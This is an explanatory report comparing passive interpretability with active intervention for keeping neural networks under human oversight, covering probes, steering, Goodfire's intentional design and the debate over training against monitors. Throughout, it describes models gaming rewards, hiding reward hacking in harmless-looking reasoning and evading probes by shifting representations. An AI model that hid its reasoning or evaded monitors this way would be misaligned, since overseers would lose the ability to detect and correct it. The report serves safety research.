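# Passive interpretability and active intervention in neural networks: which better preserves human oversight

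## What it means to read a network, to change it, and to oversee it

Passive interpretability and active intervention both use the inside of a neural network to keep it under human control. Passive interpretability means observing a trained network and trying to explain it, without changing the model people use. Active intervention means changing how the network behaves by altering its internal numbers or its training.

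Both matter most for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. A company can therefore build a capable system and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers in the field often assume that understanding a model will make it safer, but the same survey describes that assumption as largely untested. People disagree about how to use the partial understanding they have. It can serve as an independent check on the model or as a guide to repairing it, and the two uses can interfere with each other.

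### What there is to read and to change

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers, each of which works on the results of the layers before it. The network's weights are the multipliers in that arithmetic. Training sets them through many small adjustments, and afterwards they stay fixed unless somebody changes them. Activations are the values that a layer computes for one input. If someone asks a chatbot two different questions, the weights stay the same but the activations differ.

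Most language models, ChatGPT and Claude among them, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately and often supplies stored facts. Neither part overwrites the stream. Each reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step:

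stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth equals the token's initial representation plus everything the layers so far have written to it. This makes a transformer fairly easy to analyze, because a researcher can stop at a given layer and ask how much each earlier component contributed. It also means that a vector added at a middle layer reaches all the later layers, even if the person who added it doesn't know what those layers will do with it.

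Concepts rarely correspond to single entries in the list. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a popular explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Many researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to one such direction. Multiplying the activation by that direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a rough measure of how strongly the concept is present. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activation should shift the model's behaviour towards the concept.

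Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, not a law, because researchers have found concepts that spread over several interacting parts of the space. Where it holds, someone can use the same direction both to read a concept and to change it. Much of the disagreement over oversight comes from this double use.

### Sorting the methods by what they alter

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an add-on trained while the model stays frozen. Neither tool changes the model it reads. Nor does a white-box monitor, which reads a model's activations while people are using it and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. If the alarm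 cuts off a reply, the surrounding software does this, and the network's computation up to that point is the same as it would have been without the monitor.

Steering does change the computation. The operator picks a layer and adds a steering vector to its activations each time the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector

A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations over examples of wanted behaviour and over examples of unwanted behaviour, then subtract one average from the other. The weight vector of a trained probe also works. The model's own weights do not change, so removing the vector restores the original model.

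Editing changes the model's weights. ROME, an editing method from 2022, looks for the MLP that holds a particular fact and adds a small correction to one of that MLP's weight matrices. Unlearning also changes the weights, through further training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. Developers can also intervene earlier by changing the training process itself, either by filtering the data or by adding a penalty to the score that training optimizes.

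| What changes | Typical methods | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probes, sparse autoencoders, white-box monitors | No change |
| A test run | Activation patching, ablation (switching off a component) | Until the run ends |
| Activations in use | Steering vectors | As long as the operator keeps adding the vector |
| Weights | Knowledge editing, concept erasure, unlearning | Until someone restores the old weights or trains again |
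| The training process | Data filtering, added penalties or rewards | As long as the resulting weights stay in use |

This report counts a method as passive interpretability if it alters nothing or alters only a test run, and as active intervention otherwise. Activation patching is harder to classify. It copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it causes a given output. The technique is an intervention, but its purpose is to check an explanation. Researchers have no further use for the altered run once they have the answer, and the model that people rely on never changes. Patching therefore counts as passive interpretability here, because the report classifies it by purpose rather than technique.

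*Locate, Steer, and Improve* draws a similar distinction between localising, which it calls diagnosis, and steering, which it calls intervention. It classes causal tests of a model's components as diagnosis and criticises earlier surveys for blurring the two categories. The blurring is somewhat understandable. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it makes causal claims, and they count steering, along with ablation and patching, among the ways to establish those claims. A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and finding out whether the model uses it usually requires disturbing the model. Banning every disturbance, even in test runs, would therefore leave interpretability researchers with much weaker evidence.

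The words "passive" and "active" have an older meaning in this literature, which can cause confusion. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) divides interpretability methods into passive ones, which try to explain a finished network, and active ones, which change the network's architecture or training to make it easier to interpret. Its examples of active methods include a training penalty that pushes each high-level filter in an image classifier to respond to one kind of pattern, such as the heads of animals, and another that makes a network behave more like a decision tree. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still uses the terms in much the same way.

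Zhang and colleagues use "active" to describe how people get an explanation, but from here on this report uses it for a change made in order to alter what the network does. They count the animal-heads penalty as active, although its aim is to make the network easier to understand. Their category excludes steering a finished chatbot, because that changes neither the architecture nor the training.

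### One activation, one probe, one subtraction

A toy case with two numbers shows how reading and changing can come apart. Suppose that for some input a layer's activation is h = (2, 1). Researchers have trained a probe to detect flattery, meaning answers that bend to please the user. The probe has weights w = (1, 0) and a bias, or fixed offset, of −1. Its score is:

(1 × 2) + (0 × 1) − 1 = 1

A score above zero means that the probe fires. An engineer now steers the model by subtracting 1.5 along the probe's own direction. The activation becomes (0.5, 1), and the score becomes:

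(1 × 0.5) + (0 × 1) − 1 = −0.5

The probe's reading is now clean, but the subtraction guaranteed that result. Subtracting an amount *a* along w always lowers this probe's score by *a* times the squared length of w, which here is 1.5 × 1. This follows from how the score is calculated, so it would hold in any network, including one that keeps flattering exactly as before.

The effect of the subtraction on behaviour depends on what later layers use. Suppose a later layer triggers the flattering answer whenever its weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds 0.75. If it uses only the first entry, its sum drops from 2 to 0.5 and the flattery stops. If it uses only the second entry, its sum stays at 1, so the flattery continues even though the alarm no longer goes off. If it adds the two entries together, its sum falls from 3 to 1.5, which is still high enough to trigger the flattery.

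The behavior can also change while the probe's score stays the same. If an engineer subtracts 1 from the second entry of the original activation, the probe still scores 1, but the flattery stops in a network whose later layer reads only that entry. Real activations have far more than two entries, and many later components read from them, so an engineer can seldom tell by inspection which of these situations applies.

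The original probe cannot show whether the steering worked, even if it was a good detector before the subtraction, because someone chose the change to alter that probe's score. That takes other evidence, such as the model's answers to new questions or the reading of a different probe that played no part in choosing the change. This is the idea behind a held-out check, a test kept out of training so that passing it remains independent evidence.

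### What people need in order to oversee a network

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects. The overseer might intervene while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision or adjust parameters to improve results. Sterz and colleagues treat risk reduction as the main aim and set four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation to act well), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two depend more on staffing and working conditions than on network internals.

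On this account, a "mere observer" is not enough, because someone who can only watch a risk unfold, or whose stop button does not work, cannot reduce it. An engineer who can steer, edit and retrain a model at will is not enough either if they have no idea that anything is wrong with it. Reading a network mostly provides knowledge and changing it mostly provides power, so neither is oversight by itself. Some of the power an overseer needs does not depend on access to the network's internals. In one example from Sterz and colleagues, an AI tool recommends which university applicants to admit, and it may be enough that the person in charge can disregard the recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

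Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define "oversight" more narrowly. They use "control" for operational measures, taken before or during a system's use, that aim to prevent failures. Oversight is then either policy and governance or something that happens afterwards, and it focuses on detection, remedy and incentives to improve. By these definitions, training a model to refuse certain requests is control, and steering it while it runs presumably is too. They also distinguish passive from active oversight, but in a different sense. Automatic anomaly detection, for example, is passive because people do nothing until an alert arrives. The narrower definition helps regulators specify which measure they are demanding. The broader sense is better for judging the two approaches to network internals, because the narrower one separates things that people need together,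 and Manheim and Homewood themselves concede that oversight meant to prevent failures ends up requiring control.

To oversee a network after it has failed, people have to notice the failure, explain it, stop it, correct it and verify the correction. A hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues illustrates these five tasks. A user tells a medical chatbot that they passed out at home for a few seconds, and the chatbot advises going to hospital. The user objects that it was probably just stress, and the chatbot agrees.

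Somebody has to notice when a model flatters users. A reviewer might spot it in transcripts, and a probe for flattery might detect it in the thousands of conversations that nobody reads. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and the other work of oversight probably can't start without it.

The chatbot may have failed because it gave way to social pressure, or because it lacks the medical knowledge to see why fainting matters. The transcript is consistent with both explanations, and each would need a different remedy.

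Stopping the behavior is more urgent and requires less understanding. While the investigation continues, the operator can block replies about fainting, take the service offline, or add a steering vector against flattery.

Correction has to address the cause of a problem without breaking something else. For example, a chatbot that never changed its advice would no longer flatter anyone, but it would also ignore a patient who mentions a new symptom.

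Someone then has to verify that the correction works on conversations unlike those used to design it. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often lose their effect on related but distinct tasks, so fixing the original complaint is weak evidence that the correction will work elsewhere.

The older survey by Zhang and colleagues described part of this sequence. They wrote that interpretability can make failures easier to detect and can help engineers find and fix the root cause, though it does not by itself make a model more reliable. Both reading and changing a network's internals also need to show an advantage over methods that work without access to them. When Barez and colleagues match methods to safety uses, they list ordinary behavioural tests beside probes for auditing a model, and plain prompting beside steering vectors for changing its behaviour in use.

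The tasks also depend on one another. A correction aimed at a probe's score can leave the probe useless for detecting the next failure, as in the two-number case. A correction that changes the weights can also make earlier findings out of date, because test results describe the network as it was when the tests ran. The mechanism behind a behaviour can change without any visible change in performance, so an overseer who relies on an explanation from before the correction may misunderstand the current network.

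## The case for reading networks and keeping the readings out of training

An engineer who steers a model until a probe stops detecting a problem can no longer use that probe to tell whether the steering worked. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that people should read a model's internals to find out what is wrong with it, but keep those readings out of training.

Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer Anthropic, states the rule in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) when he proposes that interpretability "should function like the test set for model alignment". Alignment means that a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend. A test set is data that developers keep out of training. Developers of an image classifier, for example, train it on some of their labelled pictures and hold back the rest until the end. Otherwise, the classifier could score perfectly by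 memorising the pictures and still fail on new ones. In Amodei's comparison, the training set is everything developers already do to make a model behave, such as rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

Amodei concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on features or circuits (groups of features that work together), because the readings would stop being independent. He also advises against consulting the readings too often in a single training run. Each time developers change the training because of a reading, a little information about the test leaks into the model, though much more slowly than under direct training. Developers can therefore still make some use of the readings. Amodei compares interpretability to scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again, where the first scan guides the treatment.

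### From outputs back to internals

Proponents argue that a model's outputs are a weak basis for judging it. Training rewards answers that look good to the grader, so a model that behaves well only when graded can earn the same reward as one that always behaves well. Amodei compares testing for deception by talking to the model with looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might reveal something, but nobody would rely on them.

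Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, which gives overseers something else to check. A coding model's reasoning may include a plan to cheat on the tests even when the finished code looks fine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that reading the chain of thought will miss harms that need no complex reasoning, and that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. The brief also recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice".

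Activations are further back than the written reasoning, since they are the computation that produces it. Bronson Schoen, whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes at length, bases his case for restraint on this ordering. Developers who train on behaviour can check the written reasoning to see whether an improvement is real. If they have trained on the reasoning too, they can check the internals. But if they train on the internals and no longer see the bad behaviour, one obvious possibility is that the internals now hide it, and they have nothing further back to check.

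There is evidence that training against a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking worked at first, but with more training the model kept hacking while its reasoning looked harmless. Whether activations respond to training in the same way has to be tested separately.

The layers are also less separate than Schoen's ordering suggests. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can make the reasoning look safe while bad behaviour continues. A model trained to give safe-looking answers may also learn to produce safe-looking reasoning. Because each token depends on the tokens before it, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces that reasoning. Developers can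 therefore damage a check without training on it. This makes a check on the internals more valuable if training has left it intact, but it also makes that harder to confirm.

### Why training finds what a detector misses

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), gives the example of paying people for rat tails to get rid of rats. People respond by farming rats, so tails are no longer a reasonable sign that there are fewer rats.

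A detector of bad reasoning can have the same problem. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that optimising against such a detector selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts "that are harder to detect". The training process receives only the detector's score, which falls whether the model drops the bad reasoning or represents it in a form the detector misses.

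This could happen without any plan to deceive. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, developers find a hiring model's internal concept of race and punish the model for using it, hoping to get decisions that are provably free of discrimination. But they still reward the model for success at its tasks. If information about race helps, training can rotate the concept into a different direction or spread it over several, where the original probe no longer picks it up. In the two-number case from earlier, the information would move from the entry the probe reads to the one it doesn't read.

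*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares training against a detector to natural selection. Training removes the bad behaviours that the detector catches, later training produces new ones, and the detector catches some of those. After enough rounds, the bad behaviours that remain are mostly ones it misses. The post proposes that companies run their evaluations on the version of a model saved before any such training, and that they make this version as widely available as the one trained against the detector.

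Combining several detectors would help, but it wouldn't remove the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design (2026)* expects learned monitors to catch a lot of obvious cheating, but points out that once developers add the monitors to the reward, the combination becomes a new target with errors of its own.

Mowshowitz turns the argument into a flat prohibition. Developers may train on a model's output (X), but never on the method that produced it (M) or the technique people use to analyse that method (T), because T is how they find out that the model is misbehaving. He expects developers to be tempted to train on T because it makes a model look better at once, while much of the harm falls on other people later.

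The prohibition came under active dispute in February 2026, after *Intentional design* set out the company Goodfire's plan to use interpretability to control what models learn. Satya Benson asked on the forum LessWrong whether this was the forbidden technique under another name. Other critics worried about a company making a business of measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement, especially if it sold the service to developers of the most capable models.

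Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), calls the argument from Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz "100% right" about straightforward uses of interpretability in training language models. He allows an exception for interpretability thorough enough to detect every problematic thought, though he thinks this is unlikely to work. He also sees some hope in a different kind of AI, modelled on the brain, which stores beliefs and desires separately. If the reward changed only the desires and the interpretability tool read only the beliefs, training would put no direct pressure on what the tool reads. A language model has no such division, so a reward based on a reading can change the representations the reading depends on.

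### What a passing result is worth

Losing a check matters more when passing it is stronger evidence that a model is sound. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of a developer's models have a serious flaw, and that an internal check catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are flawed and 20 of those pass. Of the 800 sound models, 760 pass. So 20 of the 780 models that pass are flawed, or 2.6%.

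Suppose training on the check cuts its catch rate to 30% without removing any flaws. The number of flawed models that pass rises to 140, and the chance that a passing model is flawed rises to 15.6%. Amodei and Mowshowitz fear this outcome.

Their opponents reply that training on the check might also remove real flaws, as the developer hoped. If it cuts the share of flawed models from 20% to 2%, then even with the weakened check, only 1.5% of passing models are flawed, a smaller share than when the developer didn't train on the check.

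| | Check held out | Trained on, flaws remain | Trained on, most flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models per 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Flawed models that pass | 20 | 140 | 14 |
| Sound models that pass | 760 | 760 | 931 |
| Share of all models that pass | 78% | 90% | 94.5% |
| Share of passing models that are flawed | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.5% |

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the reply in general form, using Bayes' rule. Turned round so that it gives the odds of a flaw, the rule is:

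odds that a passing model is flawed = odds before the check × (share of flawed models that pass ÷ share of sound models that pass)

Training on the check can improve the odds before the check but worsen the ratio in brackets, and the product of the two determines how likely a passing model is to be flawed. With the numbers above, training would have to cut the share of flawed models from 20% to about 3.4% just to keep that likelihood the same. A cut to 10% would improve the models, but a passing model would be more likely to have a flaw than before.

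The developer can't tell from the check alone which of these has happened, because the pass rate rises either way. It goes from 78% to 90% if training has only weakened the check, and to 94.5% if training has also removed most of the flaws. To tell the two apart, the developer has to know how many models are flawed and what share of the flawed ones the check still catches. That share is easier to estimate, because researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether people find it, as Anthropic has done with teams of its own investigators, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Estimating how many models are flawed takes another measure that the training has not spoiled. So the opponents' reply may well be correct in a given case, but a developer needs a held-out check to confirm it.

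### What to do when a model fails

Another point in Yudkowsky's list is a problem for people who want to keep interpretability separate from training. Reading a network helps people notice a failure, but they still need some way to correct it. Even if researchers could see that a model of middling ability was planning to kill everyone, he argues, they wouldn't know from this how to build a stronger model that wasn't. He imagines DeepMind refusing to run such a system and Facebook's AI laboratory destroying the world two years later.

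Matt MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), offers a partial answer, which is to discard the failed model and train another by a different method. In his example, only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a slight change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, a model that passes is probably still aligned only about 10% of the time. If the developer tests only after training and tries another idea after each failure, the figure is 50%.

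MacDermott explains the difference with an example of two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence into French, and the first person who manages it speaks the language. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

Starting again is expensive. With MacDermott's numbers, only 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. At $10 billion per training run, an illustrative figure from *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, that comes to more than $50 billion. The same post recommends using a good test on cheap throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to drop, then using the best idea for the main run.

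The calculation also assumes that the ideas fail independently. Ideas from the same research community probably share assumptions, so they may share flaws. Suppose every idea has the same flaw and each model has an independent 10% chance of passing the test. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one model has passed, and every model that passes is flawed. MacDermott accepts that the method does little if alignment is rare and detectors are poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

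Keeping a check out of training is difficult even for developers who try. Mowshowitz quotes a fable in which Frog blocks the training signal from reaching the chain of thought, and Toad replies that selection pressure remains. If engineers read the reasoning and close a loophole they find in a task, they leave in place any loopholes the reasoning didn't reveal. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this risk in their 2025 work but had found no evidence of it.

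Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to a training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. The older Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

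OpenAI had a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the review, even this small share could matter. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in only a few of those attempts and received a lower reward each time, training could remove the mentions without changing the rest of the reasoning, and a general monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Activations are probably safer from this kind of accident, since a grader does not receive them unless somebody builds the connection.

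### Whether there is a check to protect

The case for restraint assumes that interpretability gives people a check worth protecting. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that it does yet. In a reply to Schoen that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also quotes, he writes that researchers haven't really shown that model internals are useful for anything important, apart from probes that detect misuse. He thinks written reasoning was easier to defend because it is easy to read and clearly useful.

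Amodei's figures support some of this doubt. When he wrote in 2025, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those numbers, researchers had identified at most about 3% of the concepts, so a model could pass inspection because nobody had found the feature that mattered. Anthropic's goal, he wrote, was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, so he was partly asking developers to protect a test that he expected to have later.

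If a held-out check catches only 30% of flawed models, 15.6% of the models that pass are flawed even before developers train on the check, so it has much less reliability to lose. Developers could then reasonably accept some damage to the check in return for fewer flaws, but that would be much harder to justify if the check caught 90% of flawed models.

Nanda also objects to the assumption that training either spoils all of a network's internals or leaves them all intact. Simple probes might stop working while more complex ones survive, and training against a probe for one concept might leave others readable. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden (2026)* accordingly proposes a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's, under which developers may train on some internal measures if they hold back others that are uncorrelated with them. This is harder than it sounds because two measures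 may share blind spots from the start, or both may get worse when developers train on only one. A second probe may therefore provide little more evidence than the first.

Schoen and Nanda disagree about what critics of a technique should have to prove. Schoen expects developers to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has shown that it hides bad behaviour, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replies that such hiding would be fairly easy to demonstrate, and that finding out how dangerous these methods are is a high priority. But he thinks critics would also have to show either that the technique doesn't do what it was meant to do or that the reading it spoils had been useful.

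## The case for using internals to change models

Overseers who only read a network's internals can learn what is wrong without gaining a new way to correct it. People who want to use internals in training consider this the main weakness of the held-out check.

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho gives the example of a ChatGPT update from April 2025 that made the chatbot flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off", but nobody traced that impression to a cause, and the problem became clear only when users complained. Ho wants engineers to be able to debug a network as programmers debug software, by tracing a fault to its source and editing it. OpenAI withdrew the update without any such tool, so the example is better evidence that these tools would help engineers find and correct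 the cause of a failure than that they are needed to stop it.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, makes a more general argument. It also warns that a deceptive model can earn the same reward as an honest one, but concludes that developers need some control over the process that produces a model's answers. Rewiring a model by hand is too difficult, because finding a direction that is active when the model cheats is much easier than working out how to remove its motivation to cheat. The post therefore expects developers to rewire models through training, guided by readings of their internals.

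### Control as a test of understanding

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued for this view before Goodfire did. In 2023 he complained that a large interpretability literature had produced few tools that engineers used on real problems. He wanted researchers to judge an explanation by what people could do with it, such as predicting how a model would handle unusual inputs or editing the model to change its behaviour, and to give an elaborate method no extra credit if a simple one worked as well. Casper still thought interpretability's main value for oversight was open-ended evaluation, so his standard applies to reading models as much as to changing them.

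*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) treated reading and control as parts of one research programme, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still describes the field in those two steps. Zou and colleagues found a direction for honesty by running a model on the same text twice, instructing it once to be honest and once to be dishonest. They subtracted the paired activations and took the direction along which the differences varied most. The inner product of this direction with a new activation (multiply entry by entry, then add) gives an honesty score, and the same direction can serve as a steering vector.

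They tested both halves on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 35.9% of the time. When the researchers instead picked answers by reading an internal direction for truthfulness, they got 49.6% to 54.2% right, depending on which examples they used to find the direction. The network therefore held information about the right answers that did not reach its output.

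Knowing this did not improve the model's answers, and neither did a prompt telling the model to be truthful. But steering the model by adding the honesty direction raised the score to 42.4%. A stronger method, which computes a new direction for each input by comparing a truthful prompt with an untruthful one, raised it to 54.0%, though it needed more than three times as much computation.

A direction that is good for reading may be useless for control. In another experiment, Zou and colleagues looked for a direction that tracked which of two situations was better for the people in them. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, found the direction that classified the situations most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed what the model wrote. They conclude that a reading deserves more trust if it also allows control. Supporters of a held-out check can accept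 this, because test runs can supply that evidence without changing the model people use. The gap on TruthfulQA is a better argument for changing that model.

Analysis of internals has also improved the design of new networks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, cites the discovery of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. That discovery led to state space models, an alternative to transformers, that performed better, though it did not improve oversight.

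### Choosing what a model learns

In February 2026, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the company's plan, which it calls "intentional design", in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He describes ordinary training as guess and check. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective and train again, hoping that their evaluations catch everything they care about. If the answers contain too many emojis, for example, they change the data and see whether the next model uses fewer.

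McGrath borrows control theory's distinction between open-loop and closed-loop systems. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for the same time however warm the room is. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and responding to it. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that closed-loop training needs a way to observe what the model is learning, which interpretability would provide, and a way to control it.

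His example is a text in which somebody does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Developers normally have to accept both effects or drop the text. Goodfire wants to separate them before the model learns either.

The separation starts from the gradient, which describes how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect its error on an example. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The algorithm that computes it, backpropagation or "backprop", works backwards from the output and also produces a gradient for the residual stream at every token. Goodfire compares this gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder:

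score of a feature = average over the text of [feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient)]

The dot stands for the inner product, which measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction. Goodfire multiplies this inner product by the feature's activation at that token and averages the results over the text. An automated system has already labeled each feature, so the result is a list of concepts, each with a number.

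In an invented example, the residual stream has three entries. A maths feature points along the first entry and a pirate feature along the second, while the autoencoder has no feature for the third. The text has two tokens, "seven" and "matey". The table reverses the gradient's sign, so a positive number means training increases an entry.

| | "seven" | "matey" |
|---|---|---|
| Push from training | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) |
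| Activation of maths feature | 2 | 0 |
| Activation of pirate feature | 0 | 3 |
| Maths contribution | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 |
| Pirate contribution | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |

The average is 0.3 for maths and 0.6 for pirate speech, so by this measure the text teaches pirate speech twice as strongly. McGrath calls the measure "somewhat hacky". On "seven", training pushes the pirate entry up by 0.1, but this adds nothing to the score because the pirate feature is inactive there. The score can therefore miss a text that teaches a model to use a concept where it didn't before.

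Goodfire's real decomposition also showed that the pirate text strengthened features nobody would have thought to look for, such as those for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So". McGrath proposes that a language model with a written set of principles should read the list of lessons from each training example and decide which to keep. A user's complaint about pirate talk could then lead directly to a change in the weights. He concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as generating maths solutions without the pirate speech. The method would help more with lessons that developers had not anticipated and so could not remove from the data.

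### Why blocking a lesson fails

McGrath says that the obvious next step, subtracting the pirate part of the gradient and training on the rest, works very poorly. In the invented case, this would change the push on "matey" from (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) to (0.1, 0, 0.5).

The text is still full of pirate speech, so the model reduces its error by producing more of it. Backprop works from the output backwards, so a subtraction at a middle layer affects only the layers before it. The later layers still get their full gradients and can learn pirate speech from them. The earlier layers may also learn to represent pirate speech along another direction, such as the third entry in the example.

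McGrath calls this "fighting backprop". The alternative is to change the training setup so that the model gains less from learning the unwanted lesson. One such method is inoculation prompting, which changes only the prompt and needs no access to internals. Suppose a model can pass a coding exercise by cheating. If its instructions forbid cheating but training rewards it, the model learns to disregard instructions. A model that cheats after the prompt says cheating is acceptable in this exercise is still following instructions, so the reward is less likely to teach it to cheat in general.

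Preventative steering applies a similar idea to activations. Developers add a vector for the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. With the pirate text, the vector would already make the model talk like a pirate, so most of the remaining error would come from the maths.

Inoculation prompting is still open-loop, because developers use the same prompt whatever an example teaches. Goodfire wants to combine such methods with the gradient readings. McGrath says algorithms exist for learning the maths without the pirate speech, but his essay does not specify one for this example. It describes the system's observation half in much more detail than its control half.

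### Nanda's case for research

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda defends this research but does not commit to using its methods in the most capable models. He argues that all training puts pressure on some proxy for what developers want. Developers accept this pressure on behaviour, mostly avoid it on written reasoning and seldom try it on internals. Nanda sees no principle behind this convention and thinks the right policy depends on facts nobody has yet established.

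He also thinks some goals are easier to specify in terms of a model's internals. For example, a developer may want a model to act well for the right reasons, and not only because it knows it is being trained or observed.

Correcting a model's motives may be the best reason to use internals, but it is also where a mistake would be hardest to detect. To train a probe that detects when a model is acting from the wrong motive, researchers need examples in which they know the motive, and they can't get those from behaviour alone. Goodfire had an easier problem when it trained a model against a probe for hallucinations, because it could check factual claims with another model and a web search. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said on a podcast that he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive.

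Nanda expects the risk to vary with the method. Developers can add a probe's score to the training loss and compute gradients through the probe. These gradients specify how to change the activations to lower the score. Developers can instead use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, without computing gradients through the probe. The model tries a task several times, and training favours the attempts that score best. Other methods add steering vectors or remove concepts during training.

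*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* explains why using a probe's output as a reward might be safer than training the model with gradients through the probe. If a model attempts a task 32 times and an accurate probe detects cheating in 16 attempts, the model was honest in nearly all of the other 16, and the probe missed cheating in only a few. Training on those 16 therefore mostly reinforces honest work. With gradients through the probe, the easiest change is to rotate one representation slightly, so that the probe no longer detects the cheating but the model still cheats.

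The argument is strongest at the start of training. If the probe misses the cheating in an attempt, that attempt may earn the full task reward with no penalty, so it could earn the highest reward of any attempt. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, recognises this problem even for his brain-like design. The reward wouldn't directly create deception that evades detection, but if it arose by chance, training would make it more common. A commenter on Nanda's post expects reinforcement learning to do more damage than gradients through the probe, because the model might learn evasions that work on many probes. Nanda replied that researchers should test this.

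He draws three more distinctions:

- Training follows the path of least resistance, so an intervention is safer if the model has another good way to do the task. A model can pass a coding exercise by writing proper code, but it can't predict pirate speech without learning some. In the coding case, the intervention only has to be harder to get round than proper code is to learn.
- He worries more about probes that developers retrain every hundred steps or so. Evading a frozen probe may leave the information where a new probe can find it. Repeated retraining closes off each evasion in turn and may end with a model that is hard to probe at all, although Nanda concedes that it would probably make the technique work better.
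- The purpose matters too. He sees little danger in using internals to make a model write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture. Training against reward hacking is more worrying, because it might also damage the ability to detect deception.

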